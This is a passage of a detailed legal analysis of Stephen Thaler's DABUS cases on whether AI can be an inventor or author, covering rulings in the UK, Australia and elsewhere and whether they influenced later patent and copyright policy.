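# Do court rulings on AI authorship and inventorship shape later AI regulation?

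## What did the cases ask, and how can a ruling shape later law?

A patent lets its owner stop others from making or selling an invention for a limited time, in return for publishing how it works. Copyright lets its owner control the copying of texts, pictures, music and software. Both bodies of law start with the creator, whom patent law calls the inventor and copyright law calls the author. For most of their history, nobody needed to ask whether the creator was human, but AI systems that write, draw and propose new devices have raised the question. Since 2018, patent and copyright offices and courts in many countries have had to answer it, often because Stephen Thaler, an American computer scientist, brought cases to make them do so.

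The courts' answers matter to people other than Thaler only if somebody acts on them, such as a legislature that amends a statute, an office that rewrites its instructions to examiners, or a regulator who borrows a definition. Determining whether that has happened requires some care, because many of the rules the courts announced existed before Thaler brought his cases.

### Inventors, authors and owners

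Section 7 of the British Patents Act 1977 defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. British judges had read this to mean a natural person (a human being, not a company or machine) well before anyone proposed a machine as an inventor. The American test, called conception, is who formed the definite and complete idea of the invention. German law has a less demanding test and accepts a person who caused the invention to come about. In copyright, the author is the person who created the work, though some statutes extend the term to computer-generated works. India's Copyright Act of 1957 gives authorship of such a work to "the person who causes the work to be created", as Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author*.

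Inventorship, the legal status of having devised an invention, does not bring ownership with it. An engineer who designs a pump at work is its inventor, but her employer usually owns the patent. In *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023), the UK Supreme Court explained that British law allows a patent to be granted only to the inventor, to someone who already had a right to the invention when it was made (typically the employer), or to someone who later acquired the right from either of them. An owner who did not invent must therefore trace a claim back to someone who did. A company can own a patent but cannot be the inventor. The courts in the DABUS cases had to decide whether a machine could be the inventor and, if not, whether the machine's owner could get a patent without an inventor.

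In substantive examination, patent offices check whether an invention is new, whether it would have been obvious to a skilled person, and whether industry can use it. In formalities examination, they check whether the papers are in order, including the naming of the inventor. In the UK, an applicant has sixteen months to file a statement naming the person they believe to be the inventor and, if that is someone else, indicating how they acquired the right to the patent.

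The office does not investigate the answer. During the Supreme Court hearing, Lord Kitchin asked what would have happened if Thaler had written down his own name. The office's counsel, Stuart Baran, replied that nothing would have happened, adding, "We don't check the electoral roll." The High Court's *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2025) reproduces the exchange. *DABUS at the European Patent Office*, by the law firm CMS, describes the same practice there. Other people can contest a named inventor later, which is one reason the name goes on the public register. But at the application stage, the rule against machine inventors affects only applicants who volunteer that a machine did the work.

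Copyright needs even less paperwork, because in most countries it arises when the author makes the work, without an application. The United States and India also keep registers, and their officials check whether a work is original and who its author is. An applicant who names a machine as the author runs into trouble on the question of authorship.

### DABUS and the campaign

DABUS, short for Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience, is an AI system that Thaler built and owns. Ireland and Lohr, in *'DABUS'*, quote a description of it as "a type of connectionist artificial intelligence", meaning one made of artificial neural networks. Thaler went further, telling Managing IP for its report *DABUS* that the system is "sentient", but none of the cases depended on that claim.

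On 17 October 2018 Thaler applied to the UK Intellectual Property Office for a patent on a food and drink container. Its wall has a fractal profile, a repeating pattern of pits and bulges that lets containers lock together, improves grip and speeds up heat transfer. On 7 November he filed a second application, for an emergency beacon whose light pulses about four times a second in a fractal rhythm meant to attract attention. Both forms stated that Thaler was not the inventor but named no one else. On 23 July 2019 he filed the missing statements, naming DABUS as the inventor. When the office objected, his patent attorney answered that the invention was "entirely and solely conceived by DABUS" and asked for a hearing.

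The Artificial Inventor Project, the campaign behind the filings, says on its website that the UK office will assess novelty and inventiveness before applicants have to name the inventor. This let the campaign show that its inventions were patentable before it raised the question of an AI inventor. It reports that both applications passed this preliminary examination.

The campaign gives several reasons for naming the machine. One is honesty, since a false statement about inventorship can bring criminal penalties in the United States and Canada. Another is fairness to human inventors, whose credit is devalued when a person takes credit for a machine's work. The main reason is economic. The campaign argues that patents on AI-generated inventions, those that an AI system produces with no human contribution that the law counts as inventive, would encourage people to build inventive machines,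 publish results they might otherwise keep secret, and pay to bring products to market. It points to medicines, where clinical testing costs far more than the initial discovery.

Canada's Patent Appeal Board responded to the economic argument by saying that AI systems "do not need incentives", according to an article on Mondaq. That is only a partial answer, because Thaler's claim concerns the incentives of the people who own and run the machines, and they may want patents on what the machines produce. Whether such patents would lead to more inventions is an economic question, and the DABUS tribunals had no evidence to settle it.

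They had little evidence about the machine either. Thaler asserted in a written statement that DABUS had received only general training in the field, that nobody had set it the problem, and that the machine itself had identified the idea as new and important. The UK office had no power to question these claims. Autonomous invention therefore became an assumed fact, which a court accepts for the purposes of a case without testing it, and the UK Supreme Court noted that nobody had ever investigated whether it was true. The US Patent and Trademark Office likewise declined to determine who or what had created the invention. The UK Supreme Court added that if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor and to have used DABUS as a sophisticated tool, the outcome "might well have been different". That would have been an AI-assisted invention, which a person makes using an AI system while contributing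 something of their own, and such inventions cause much less legal difficulty.

Lord Kitchin called the UK appeal one of a number of test cases, meaning cases brought mainly to obtain a ruling on a point of law. The campaign planned to bring them in multiple countries. On 17 September 2019 Thaler filed an international application under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which lets an applicant start the patent process in many countries with one document. The campaign used it to seek patents on the two inventions in 18 jurisdictions.

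### The owner of the tree

Thaler argues that although DABUS cannot own anything, the patent should go to him under accession, an old doctrine of property law under which the owner of a thing also owns what it produces. The owner of a tree owns its fruit, and the owner of a cow owns its calf. The Artificial Inventor Project adds the examples of a painting made by someone's 3D printer, bitcoin mined by someone's computers, and the goodwill of a business.

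English lawyers know the doctrine from Blackstone's eighteenth-century *Commentaries on the Laws of England*. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Can AI qualify as an "inventor" for the purposes of patent law?* (2021), all of Blackstone's examples concern new tangible property that comes from existing tangible property. An invention is information, and English law recognises no property in information as such, even when it is confidential. Under the Patents Act, the property in an invention is the right to apply for a patent on it.

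According to *UKSC rejects Thaler and DABUS* (IPwars, 2023), the Supreme Court rejected the argument on two grounds. The first, which was enough on its own, was that DABUS was not an inventor, so no rights arose for anyone to claim. The second was that the doctrine of accession, which gives the owner of a cow its calves, does not extend to ideas.

Thaler's list fairly answers the second objection, since bitcoin and goodwill are intangible and still have owners. But the reason for the rule about calves doesn't apply to ideas. Only one farmer can keep a given calf, so the law has to say which. Any number of people can use the same idea at once, and without a patent they are all free to do so, so the idea needs no owner. A patent is an exception to that freedom, which the legislature grants on its own terms. An argument from general property law has to show that those terms allow it, and in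 Britain the words "and to no other person" ruled it out.

The accession argument has done only slightly better elsewhere. In 2021 an Australian judge found that the machine's owner had the clearest claim to the patent, but an appeal court reversed him. The Canadian board also rejected accession, and Thaler has raised it again on appeal. In India the patent office held that owning an AI system, its source code or its hardware does not make anyone an inventor.

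### What 18 jurisdictions decided

The table starts from the campaign's own list of 6 March 2026. The South African date comes from Managing IP, the date of the US appeal ruling from Foley & Lardner (2022), and the Indian date from the IP Helpdesk's *India's Patent Office Rejects AI as Inventor in Landmark DABUS Decision* (2026). Sanft gives the date of the Canadian appeal. The firm Bennett Jones expected a judge to hear that appeal in the second half of 2026 (*Appeal Filed Thaler Challenges Refusal to Recognize AI*). "Final" means no further appeal is possible.

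| Jurisdiction | Position | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Granted, with DABUS as inventor | Published 28 July 2021 |
| Germany | Court accepted a form naming Thaler as inventor; application back with the patent office | Utility model (a lesser right) 2022; court ruling 11 June 2024 |
| Switzerland | Court barred DABUS as inventor but let a human be named | 2025 |
| United Kingdom | Refused, final | Office 4 December 2019; Supreme Court 20 December 2023; second attempt failed in the High Court 1 September 2025 |
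| European Patent Office | Refused twice, final | Appeals dismissed 21 December 2021 and 5 February 2026 |
| United States | Refused, final | Appeal court August 2022; Supreme Court declined the case 24 April 2023 |
| Australia | One judge accepted DABUS; reversed on appeal, final | 2021; reversed 2022 |
| Japan | Refused, final | Intellectual Property High Court 30 January 2025 |
| Israel, Taiwan, Saudi Arabia | Refused, final | By March 2026 |
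| New Zealand | Refused; appeal undecided on 9 March 2026 | Office 2022; High Court 17 March 2023; Court of Appeal hearing set for 24 February 2026 |
| Canada | Refused; under appeal | Board June 2025; appeal filed 5 December 2025 |
| South Korea | Refused; appeal pending in March 2026 | Courts 30 June 2023 and 16 May 2024 |
| China | Refused; before the Beijing Intellectual Property Court in March 2026 | Court case registered 2024 |
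| Brazil | Refused; appeal pending in March 2026 | By March 2026 |
| India | Refused | 2026, reported 27 July |
| Singapore | Awaiting first examination in March 2026 | None yet |

South Africa's grant carries little weight as a decision on the law. The patent office there checks formalities and does not examine inventions substantively. The campaign replies that naming an inventor is itself a formality, so the office did approve the disputed item. That is true, but the office published no reasons that anyone elsewhere could follow or dispute.

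India's patent office rejected the machine inventor and also found the food container obvious in light of earlier designs. The British courts had accepted, for the purposes of the case, that the container was new and inventive. If the Indian examiner is right, the container would not qualify for a patent whoever invented it.

Sookman (2025), a Canadian lawyer, writes that Thaler has lost consistently around the world, but Thaler's campaign counts Germany and Switzerland as successes. Thaler's side says the Swiss court overturned the patent office's rejection, while Novagraaf, in *AI-assisted inventions*, says it upheld the refusal to list DABUS. Both descriptions can fit a ruling that kept the machine off the form but allowed a person to be named. The German and Swiss decisions are the two court rulings that still stand in Thaler's favour, and both require a human name on the form.

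Thaler has sometimes named himself as inventor but qualified the claim. Two days after his defeat in the UK Supreme Court, he filed a new form on a related application that named himself as inventor and added that DABUS had conceived the invention. The hearing officer refused to accept "this latest change of mind". The European Patent Office, which examines patents centrally for its member states, ruled on a similar filing in February 2026. According to the EPO's *Abstract on Article 081 EPC for the decision T0528/25 of 05.02.2026* (2026), Thaler designated himself and attached a note that he was "not an inventor under traditional criteria". The appeal board held that the two statements together did not clearly designate anybody, and it rejected several rewordings for similar reasons.

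The same board stressed that AI-generated inventions are not unpatentable. In passages quoted in Just Patent Law's *T 0528/25* (2026), it reasoned that even developing an invention with an AI machine takes "some human input or influence", so in principle one can find a natural person who made a causal contribution and name that person. The blog also pointed out that the board wrote "legally capable person" rather than "human", and asked whether this might leave some room for AI inventors if a country ever gives an AI agent legal capacity. Perhaps it does, but the phrase did not affect the outcome, because the machine in this case has no legal capacity anywhere.

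Thaler has made similar claims in copyright. He lost in the United States over a picture for which he claimed no human author. In India, he applied to register the artwork *A Recent Entrance to Paradise* with DABUS as author and himself as owner. In August 2026, the Registrar of Copyrights found that the work was original and that Thaler, who designed the system and chose its training and inputs, had caused the picture to exist. He could apparently have registered it by naming himself as author. He declined to amend the application unconditionally, and the Registrar rejected it. On 26 November 2026, the Delhi High Court asked the Copyright Office to respond to his appeal. The next hearing is in March 2027.

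### Reading a statute and writing one

Nearly all the tribunals insisted that they were only interpreting the law. Interpreting a statute means deciding what its existing words mean and how they apply to the facts, while making one means choosing the words. The UK Supreme Court said it had only to interpret the Patents Act 1977. It treated whether machine-generated advances should be patentable, and whether the meaning of "inventor" ought to expand, as policy questions outside the appeal, because they concerned incentives and what should be required in exchange for a monopoly.

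The line is harder to maintain when a statute doesn't mention AI. In a 2022 passage quoted by the patent firm Madderns, New Zealand's Assistant Commissioner of Patents reasoned that if legislators had wanted to allow inventions by "non-humans such as artificial intelligences", they would have written that into the Act. Thaler's barrister, Clive Elliott, drew the opposite conclusion. He told RNZ, for its report *Can artificial intelligence legally be an inventor?*, that Parliament knew about artificial intelligence when it passed the Act in 2013 and did not exclude it. In Canada, Thaler argues that the meaning of "inventor" should change with technology and that the patent commissioner wrongly tied it to the past.

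This argument has some force. General words in old statutes do cover new things, and patent law could hardly work if "invention" covered only what people had imagined when the statute was enacted. But the statute's silence supports both sides equally, so judges look to the surrounding provisions. These give the inventor a right to be named and make everyone else's title derive from the inventor. Anyone who reads "inventor" to include machines has to explain what these provisions would mean for an inventor that can neither hold a right nor transfer one. The New Zealand High Court dismissed Thaler's appeal and, as the headline of Henry Hughes' *NZ High Court kicks Thaler AI inventor bid for touch* suggests, left the question to the legislature.

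An interpretive ruling binds the office concerned and the lower courts, but only within one jurisdiction. Foreign judges may find it persuasive but are free to ignore it, and the domestic legislature can replace it at any time. Any wider effect depends on what other institutions decide.

### Five things that can follow a ruling

A legislature may codify a judge-made rule by writing it into a statute, and the rule can then remain law after judges abandon it. British courts long used a four-step test, named Aerotel after the case that set it out, to decide when an invention is no more than a computer program. Chapman Tripp's *AI & software patents* (2026) reports that New Zealand put the first three steps into section 11 of its Patents Act 2013. On 11 February 2026 the UK Supreme Court abandoned Aerotel in a case about an artificial neural network. The three steps remain in New Zealand's Act,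 and the firm suggests that removing them may require an amendment.

A ruling can also lead a legislature to reverse it. The US Supreme Court held in 1968 and 1974 that cable television systems could relay broadcasts without infringing copyright, and Congress overturned both rulings in the Copyright Act of 1976. Such a statute is often the clearest sign that a ruling influenced later law, though not in the way the judges intended.

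Intellectual property offices can respond to rulings faster than parliaments can, by publishing guidance on how they will apply the law, though this guidance does not bind courts. Australia's patent office did this after Australian courts took a more generous view of computer-implemented inventions. Henry Hughes (2026) reports that the office substantially rewrote the relevant parts of its examination manual, with release due in the week of 16 March, less than six weeks after the High Court of Australia refused to hear the office's appeal.

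A court or office can also make a referral, a statement that the legislature should decide the question. The UK office did this in its 2019 decision at the start of the DABUS litigation. It accepted that there was "a legitimate question" about how the patent system should handle machine inventions, and urged a wider debate before anyone tried to force them into the existing law. A referral is easy to make and binds nobody, so it counts as influence only if reform follows and can be traced at least partly to it.

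The last possibility is that a ruling changes nothing. New Zealand's patent office announced on 12 March 2026 that it would not change its practice in light of the British court's move away from Aerotel. That was a considered decision, but outsiders can find it hard to tell whether an office that keeps its practice has considered a ruling or never looked at it.

### A test for influence

Two questions help sort these responses. Did the rule exist before the ruling? And does the later statute, manual or regulation cite the ruling, or was it visibly written in response to it?

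The requirement of a human inventor predates the DABUS rulings. A British judge stated in 2004 that the inventor is the natural person who came up with the inventive concept, and the House of Lords approved this in 2007. When the US office refused Thaler in February 2020, it relied on two earlier appeal court decisions and its own examination manual. The UK and European offices had also refused him by then, and no court had yet ruled on DABUS. In Canada, the Federal Court had already observed that the case law "assumes" an inventor to be a natural person. A later rule that inventors must be human could therefore have come from any of these sources, and the fact that a DABUS judgment was in the news first does not show that the rule came from it.

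The rule already existed, but the older cases involved people and companies, not machines. Ireland and Lohr found little guidance or debate on AI inventorship in Britain, the United States or Europe before the first DABUS refusals. Applying the rule to AI was new, so a text that specifically addresses machines may have been influenced by Thaler even when the underlying rule was not.

The second question also has a weakness, because an official may cite a judgment to support a practice the office would have kept anyway, and a drafter may respond to a judgment without naming it. The Australian manual passes on both counts because the office changed its practice and gave the court's decision as the reason. Section 11 of New Zealand's Act passes without a citation because its steps are recognisably those of the British test. If a text neither names a ruling nor borrows its language, and its rule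 is older than the case, it is sensible to presume that the ruling did not cause it.

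## Did the UK Supreme Court's DABUS ruling lead to new law?

Parliament had not changed the Patents Act's provisions on inventors by September 2025, when the High Court set them out in the same words the Court of Appeal had quoted four years earlier. Thaler's case had some effect on British policy, but that effect came from a decision a patent official made in 2019, before any judge had heard the case.

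### The patent office and the lower courts

Huw Jones, an official, heard the case for the Comptroller-General, the head of the UK Intellectual Property Office. On 4 December 2019 he decided that DABUS could not be an inventor because it was not a person, and that owning DABUS did not entitle Thaler to apply. Section 13 of the Act treats an application as withdrawn if the applicant does not file an adequate statement of inventorship in time, so both applications lapsed. In the same decision, Jones called for a wider debate on reform because "times have changed and technology has moved on", as quoted by the patent attorney firm HGF.

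Mr Justice Marcus Smith dismissed Thaler's appeal on 21 September 2020 and called his claim to the patents hopeless. On his reasoning, naming DABUS as the inventor was no better than naming one's cat. But HSF Kramer's *Human says no* (2020) reports that he saw nothing improper in arguing that the owner or controller of an AI system is the "actual deviser" of what it produces. Thaler had declined to argue this because he thought he would be taking credit for an invention that was not his. The judge also accepted that existing law might make inventions with no related human input unpatentable. According to Bird & Bird's *Patents*, he said that the remedy was legislation, which would need international agreement through the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and copyright.

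A year later, all three Court of Appeal judges in *Thaler v Comptroller* (2021) agreed that only a person can be an inventor, but they disagreed about what an applicant has to put on the form.

Lord Justice Birss, who dissented, called the case "an object lesson in the risks of advocacy being distracted by glamour". He thought it was really about how the patent office should process applications, and he examined the history of the law, which neither side had argued. Under the Patents Act 1949, an applicant had to name the inventor and, if applying in the inventor's place, file the inventor's written assent. Anyone could challenge a patent on the ground that its owner had not been entitled to apply for it. In 1970 an official review, the Banks Committee, recommended scrapping most of this because employers often could not tell exactly whose assent they needed and the office could not check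 the declarations. The 1977 Act therefore requires applicants only to say whom they believe to be the inventor.

Birss concluded that the form exists to put information on the public record. Thaler had stated his honest belief that no human made the inventions and explained why he thought the patents should be his. Birss thought this was enough, and that the office should grant patents that named no inventor. Somebody with a better right could then come forward and claim them. If nobody did, Thaler's claim would go untested. Birss thought Parliament had designed the Act to allow this.

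Lord Justice Arnold and Lady Justice Elisabeth Laing agreed with much of the history. They also accepted that the office does not investigate whether a statement of inventorship is true, but thought Thaler's statement failed before that question arose, because the Act requires the name of a person and his answer was, in Arnold's words, "a legal impossibility". Laing added that Birss had contradicted himself by holding that Thaler had identified the person he believed to be the inventor, then saying in the next sentence that the statement identified no person.

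That point is hard to rebut, because the Act's words are "identifying the person or persons". Birss had the stronger argument about consequences. He said that if Thaler had falsely claimed to be the inventor, the office would have taken his word and "the patents would have gone to grant". Arnold answered only that nobody had accused Thaler of lying, so the court did not need to consider what would happen to an applicant who lied.

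The majority said little about reform. Arnold said the appeal was "not an occasion for debating what the law ought to be". Laing wrote that if machines' inventions are to receive patents, "the 1977 Act will have to be amended".

### What the Supreme Court decided

The UK Supreme Court heard Thaler's appeal on 2 March 2023 and unanimously dismissed it on 20 December, with Lord Kitchin writing for all five justices. He held that a machine such as DABUS could not be an "inventor" under the Act, because an inventor must be a natural person. Thaler had no right to the patents as the machine's owner either, because every right to a patent starts with a human inventor, and the rule that a cow's owner also owns its calves could not substitute for one. The patent office was entitled to treat the applications as withdrawn, since Thaler had named no person as inventor and had relied on a source of entitlement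 that the law does not recognise. The Chartered Institute of Patent Attorneys had intervened in support of Birss's reasoning, without success.

Kitchin did not decide whether machine-generated advances should be patentable, which he treated as a policy question, though he added that recent progress in AI might have made such questions more important than when Thaler applied. He also quoted and agreed with Laing's sentence about amending the Act, which makes the judgment a weak referral to Parliament.

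The disclaimer is narrower than it might seem, because Kitchin also held that section 7 of the Act gives nobody a right to a patent for something a machine generated autonomously. Under existing law, then, nobody can patent an invention in Britain if no human devised it, and the court left open only whether Parliament should change that. Case law already required inventors to be human, but the judgment newly ruled out patents without an inventor, which Birss, a senior patent judge, had thought the Act allowed.

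### Thaler tries his own name

Two days after the Supreme Court's ruling, Thaler filed a form naming himself as inventor. His appeal over that form reached the High Court in 2025, where Michael Tappin, sitting as a deputy judge, had to decide whether the patent office can ever reject a form that names a human being.

Tappin held that the patent office can reject an applicant's statement of who the inventor is if the statement is "obviously defective" on the applicant's own information. He gave the example of an applicant who lists himself and Dr X as inventors, then explains that Dr X devised the invention and that he is merely her employer. Thaler's papers had the same flaw, because they named him as the inventor and then repeated his account of DABUS inventing on its own. Thaler argued that the Supreme Court's ruling had changed his understanding of the law, but Tappin pointed out that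 the ruling had not changed what makes a human an inventor. Thaler also lost on timing. His new application could keep the filing date of an earlier one only if he filed it while the earlier one was still pending, and that one had lapsed eleven months before.

Thaler had also argued that nobody knows how much a person must contribute to count as the inventor of something an AI system generated. He suggested four possibilities: designing or training the system, causing it to produce the invention, owning it, or being the first person to see the value of its output. Tappin said this was not the occasion to discuss the question. On 21 November 2025 the High Court refused permission to appeal, and Tappin described the grounds as "lengthy and in places incoherent or misconceived". Thaler could still ask the Court of Appeal for permission.

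For people who use AI in research, how much they must contribute to count as inventors matters far more than whether DABUS can be one, and British courts may not decide that question for a long time. The patent office does not check the inventor named on the form. As Birss explained, only a person who has established their own right to a patent can have it revoked on the ground that the owner was not entitled to it. Someone who relies heavily on an AI system and doesn't disclose it therefore has no obvious opponent on that ground. Tappin raised the possibility of requiring applicants to declare AI-generated inventions, but said it was not for him to decide. Bosse (2025) agrees in *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* that the court had no basis to intervene without such a requirement from the office or Parliament.

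### What the government did meanwhile

The table puts the cases and the government's decisions in date order.

| Date | Cases | Government policy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 December 2019 | Patent office refuses Thaler and asks for a wider debate | |
| September 2020 | High Court dismisses his appeal | Call for views on AI and intellectual property is open |
| 23 March 2021 | | Response to the call for views |
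| 21 September 2021 | Court of Appeal dismisses his appeal by two to one | |
| 29 October 2021 | | Consultation on copyright and patents opens |
| 28 June 2022 | | No change planned to the law on inventors or computer-generated works |
| 20 December 2023 | Supreme Court dismisses his appeal | |
| December 2024 to February 2025 | | Consultation on copyright and AI |
| 1 September 2025 | High Court rejects Thaler's attempt to name himself | |
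| 11 February 2026 | Supreme Court rules on neural networks | |
| March 2026 | | Report favours ending protection for computer-generated works, but not yet |

Thaler's influence is easiest to see in the call for views, where the UK government summarised the patent office's DABUS decision in a box of its own and repeated Jones's opinion that there should be a debate about whether patent law was fit for purpose. The government took up that request, so the case clearly influenced it, but through an official's decision rather than a court judgment. That influence may not have been decisive. IPWatchdog's *UK Judge Upholds Refusal of DABUS Patents* (2020) noted that the US patent office and the World Intellectual Property Organization had also launched consultations on such questions, so Britain might have held one without Thaler.

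The UK government's *Government response to call for views on artificial intelligence and intellectual property* (2021) led to a fuller consultation that autumn. The UK government (2021) asked whether and how to protect AI-devised inventions, whether to keep copyright in works with no human author, and how copyright should treat text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. CREATe, a copyright research centre at the University of Glasgow, warned in its response, *Artificial intelligence and intellectual property*, that policymakers were poorly placed to judge reforms because evidence was so scarce.

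The result came on 28 June 2022. As Locke Lord (2022), a law firm, summarised it, the government planned a broad new copyright exception for data mining and no change on the other two subjects. The government said it would pursue the question of inventors in international discussions. The reason was practical, because companies usually want patents in many countries at once, and a company that could name a machine as inventor in Britain would still have to name a person almost everywhere else. Marcus Smith had made a similar point in 2020, though it would have been obvious to anyone who works with patent treaties.

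The government settled its position eight months before the Supreme Court heard Thaler's appeal, and the judgment confirmed the law that ministers had already chosen to keep. The patent office had asked for a public debate. In the Court of Appeal, its lawyers repeatedly argued that the appeal must fail because a consultation was under way, and Birss replied that this did not advance the issues. The judges left reform to Parliament, and the government, having consulted, proposed none. Because the office won at every stage, ministers got the outcome they wanted without changing the law. If Birss had persuaded one colleague, Britain would have begun granting patents with no inventor, and the government would have had to decide whether to legislate against them.

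### Section 9(3), a copyright rule without cases

Copyright law already contains something close to what Thaler wanted from patent law. Section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers computer-generated literary, dramatic, musical and artistic works, meaning those with no human author. Mondaq's *UK government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* quotes the section, which treats whoever undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Protection lasts 50 years. Laing had observed in the DABUS appeal that a machine could not be an inventor "absent a statutory deeming provision", a rule that requires courts to treat something as true whether or not it is. Section 9(3) is such a rule, although it makes a person the author, not the machine.

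Almost no judge has had to apply this rule. The best-known judgment, *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), concerned a computer pool game. David Kitchin, who later wrote the DABUS ruling, held that if the images on the screen were computer-generated, the arrangements had been made by the man who designed the game and wrote its program, not by the player. It isn't clear who makes the arrangements when an AI system turns a written request into a picture. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* assumes that the author will usually be the person who types the prompt, but a company that built the system could argue that the user is more like the player.

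The lack of cases probably has several causes. Britain has no copyright register, so Thaler could not raise the question by filing an application, as he did with patents. It can come up only when someone copies a work, the owner sues, and the defendant disputes that the work has a human author. The owner has good reason to claim an ordinary human contribution, because copyright then normally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Section 9(3) is also hard to reconcile with the general test of originality. In the DABUS appeal Arnold described an original photograph as one that is the photographer's own "intellectual creation", and it is difficult to say whose intellectual creation a work without a human author would be. An owner who relied on section 9(3) would risk losing on that point.

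The government left the section unchanged in 2022 and returned to it in the consultation on copyright and AI that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, which was mainly about whether AI companies may train their systems on copyright works. Hogan Lovells' *AI and copyright* explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required ministers to report by 18 March 2026 on the use of copyright works in AI development. The Act did not require them to cover computer-generated works, but the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) discusses them because the consultation had asked about them.

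The government says in the report that it would prefer to remove the protection. RPC records that 78% of online respondents did not want to keep it, commonly because they thought it made machine-made works compete with human ones. Respondents chose to take part, so that figure is no guide to public opinion. The SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright* gives a better reason for removing it, the finding that there is minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection or that it materially affects creativity or innovation. A post on the IPKat blog, *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published*, mentions a comparison with the United States and China, which both have far more investment in AI and no specific rule protecting AI-generated works, although Chinese courts have found in some cases that copyright exists.

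According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the proposed repeal would affect only wholly computer-generated works. A person who used an AI system and made a creative contribution would still have ordinary copyright. Mishcon de Reya's *Copyright and AI* (2026) reports that removal looks likely but that the government has put off the decision while it monitors developments. As of summer 2026, repeal was still the government's preferred option and the section was still in force.

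Litigation seems to have played very little part in the present proposal to abolish protection for computer-generated works. The government gave economic reasons, and there was no British ruling on an AI-generated work for it to adopt or reverse. If anything, the lack of litigation helped, since a right that hardly anyone goes to court over is easier to abolish. DABUS may have helped indirectly, because the call for views that cited it led to the 2021 consultation, which covered computer-generated works as well as AI inventions. But that consultation ended with no change to section 9(3), and the present proposal came out of the later debate about AI training.

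### Emotional Perception, a ruling that changed practice

A second AI case, about what can be patented rather than who invented it, had a more direct effect. European patent law, which the British Act follows here, excludes "programs for computers" from patents, but only to the extent that an application relates to a program "as such". Emotional Perception AI, a British company, applied for a patent on a system that uses an artificial neural network to recommend music and other media files. The office refused the application as a computer program. When the High Court sided with the company in November 2023, the office told examiners to stop objecting to neural networks on this ground. The office withdrew that instruction when the Court of Appeal restored the refusal in July 2024.

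On 11 February 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled against the patent office in *Emotional Perception AI Limited v Comptroller General of Patents* (2026). The company lost one argument, because the justices held that a neural network is a program for a computer. According to the headnotes in IPPT's *Artificial Neural Networks are “programs for computers”* (2026), they saw no reason to limit "computer" to conventional digital machines. But the court allowed the appeal because the company had claimed a system that includes hardware. According to JUVE Patent's *Emotional Perception and 8 New Square reopen AI case at Supreme Court*, an invention that needs physical hardware is not a program "as such", however commonplace the hardware.

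To reach that result, the court abandoned the Aerotel test as a misreading of the European Patent Convention and adopted the approach the European Patent Office's highest appeal board took in its 2021 decision G 1/19. The UK patent office had argued that both approaches lead to the same results. Mondaq's *Emotional Perception* says the justices found this impossible to prove and, in any case, a poor reason not to follow the European decision.

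Three of the five justices, including Kitchin, had also sat in Thaler's case. They read "computer" broadly enough to cover new technology after refusing to do the same for "inventor". The two readings are consistent because the Patents Act's ownership rules require an inventor who can hold rights, while nothing in the Act depends on a computer being digital.

Kitchin's DABUS ruling upheld the patent office's existing practice, so its examiners could carry on as before, but the 2026 ruling removed the test they applied, without any action by Parliament. The court sent the application back to the office to examine the remaining issues rather than granting the company its patent. Mondaq expects the main issue to be inventive step, the requirement that an invention not be obvious. Under the European approach, almost any claim that mentions hardware gets past the exclusion. When assessing inventive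 step, however, examiners disregard features that do not help to solve a technical problem, and recommending a song may not count as one.

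## What did Australia do after its courts disagreed about AI inventors?

The Federal Court of Australia was the only court in Thaler's DABUS cases to hold that a machine can be an inventor, and its own appeal bench reversed that ruling less than nine months later. The Australian government had sought the reversal. Since then, its main work on AI and creators has been about copyright, and that work grew out of ministers' meetings with the creative industries, not the DABUS case.

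### Justice Beach's case for a machine inventor

Thaler's international application reached IP Australia, the patent office, in September 2020. A 2015 regulation requires such applicants to name the inventor. On 9 February 2021 the Deputy Commissioner of Patents decided that a machine's name did not meet this requirement, so the application lapsed. Thaler sought judicial review, and on 30 July 2021 Justice Beach of the Federal Court of Australia set the decision aside in *Thaler v Commissioner of Patents* (2021).

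The Patents Act 1990 does not define "inventor". The Commissioner's lawyers relied on dictionaries, which describe an inventor as someone who invents. Beach answered that "inventor" is an agent noun, a word for whatever performs an action, and that such nouns can name people or things, as "dishwasher" and "lawnmower" do. "Computer" used to mean a person who made calculations. Dictionaries record past usage, so they would not have defined an inventor as "something that invents" before a thing had invented anything. Beach also pointed out that courts had broadened the legal idea of an invention as technology changed. "Invention" and "inventor" both go back to one section of the English Statute of Monopolies of 1624, and he saw little sense in broadening only the first.

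He then turned to section 2A, a purpose clause that Parliament had recently added. It describes a patent system that "promotes economic wellbeing through technological innovation" and the spread of technology. Beach reasoned, as Thaler's campaign does, that patents on machines' inventions would encourage both innovation and disclosure. He took the point about disclosure from a 2016 article by Ryan Abbott, the law professor who leads that campaign, according to Patentology's *DABUS Down* (2022). He also drew on Abbott's warning that if the law requires a human inventor, that person might be whoever first notices that the machine's output is valuable, even an intern.

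The hardest part was entitlement. Section 15(1) allows a patent to go only to a person who fits one of four descriptions:

- (a) the inventor
- (b) someone who would have a right to an assignment of the patent once the office granted it
- (c) someone who "derives title to the invention from the inventor", or from a person in (b)
- (d) the legal representative of a dead person in any of these groups

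Beach accepted that DABUS could not apply for a patent, own one or assign one. But he read the list as settling who may receive a patent, not who or what may invent. Thaler might qualify under (b), because he could demand the patent from a thief who had patented the invention, without any inventor transferring anything to him. Thaler also seemed to qualify under (c), because to "derive" something can mean to obtain it, and he obtained the invention the moment his machine produced it. Here Beach accepted the old argument about calves and fruit that British judges rejected. He added that Thaler possessed the invention, owned the computer and had kept the result unpublished. Beach thought none of this needed a final answer yet because any grant was years away.

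### The Full Court's answer

The Commissioner appealed to the Full Court of the Federal Court of Australia. In *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022), decided on 13 April, all five judges ruled against Thaler in a joint judgment.

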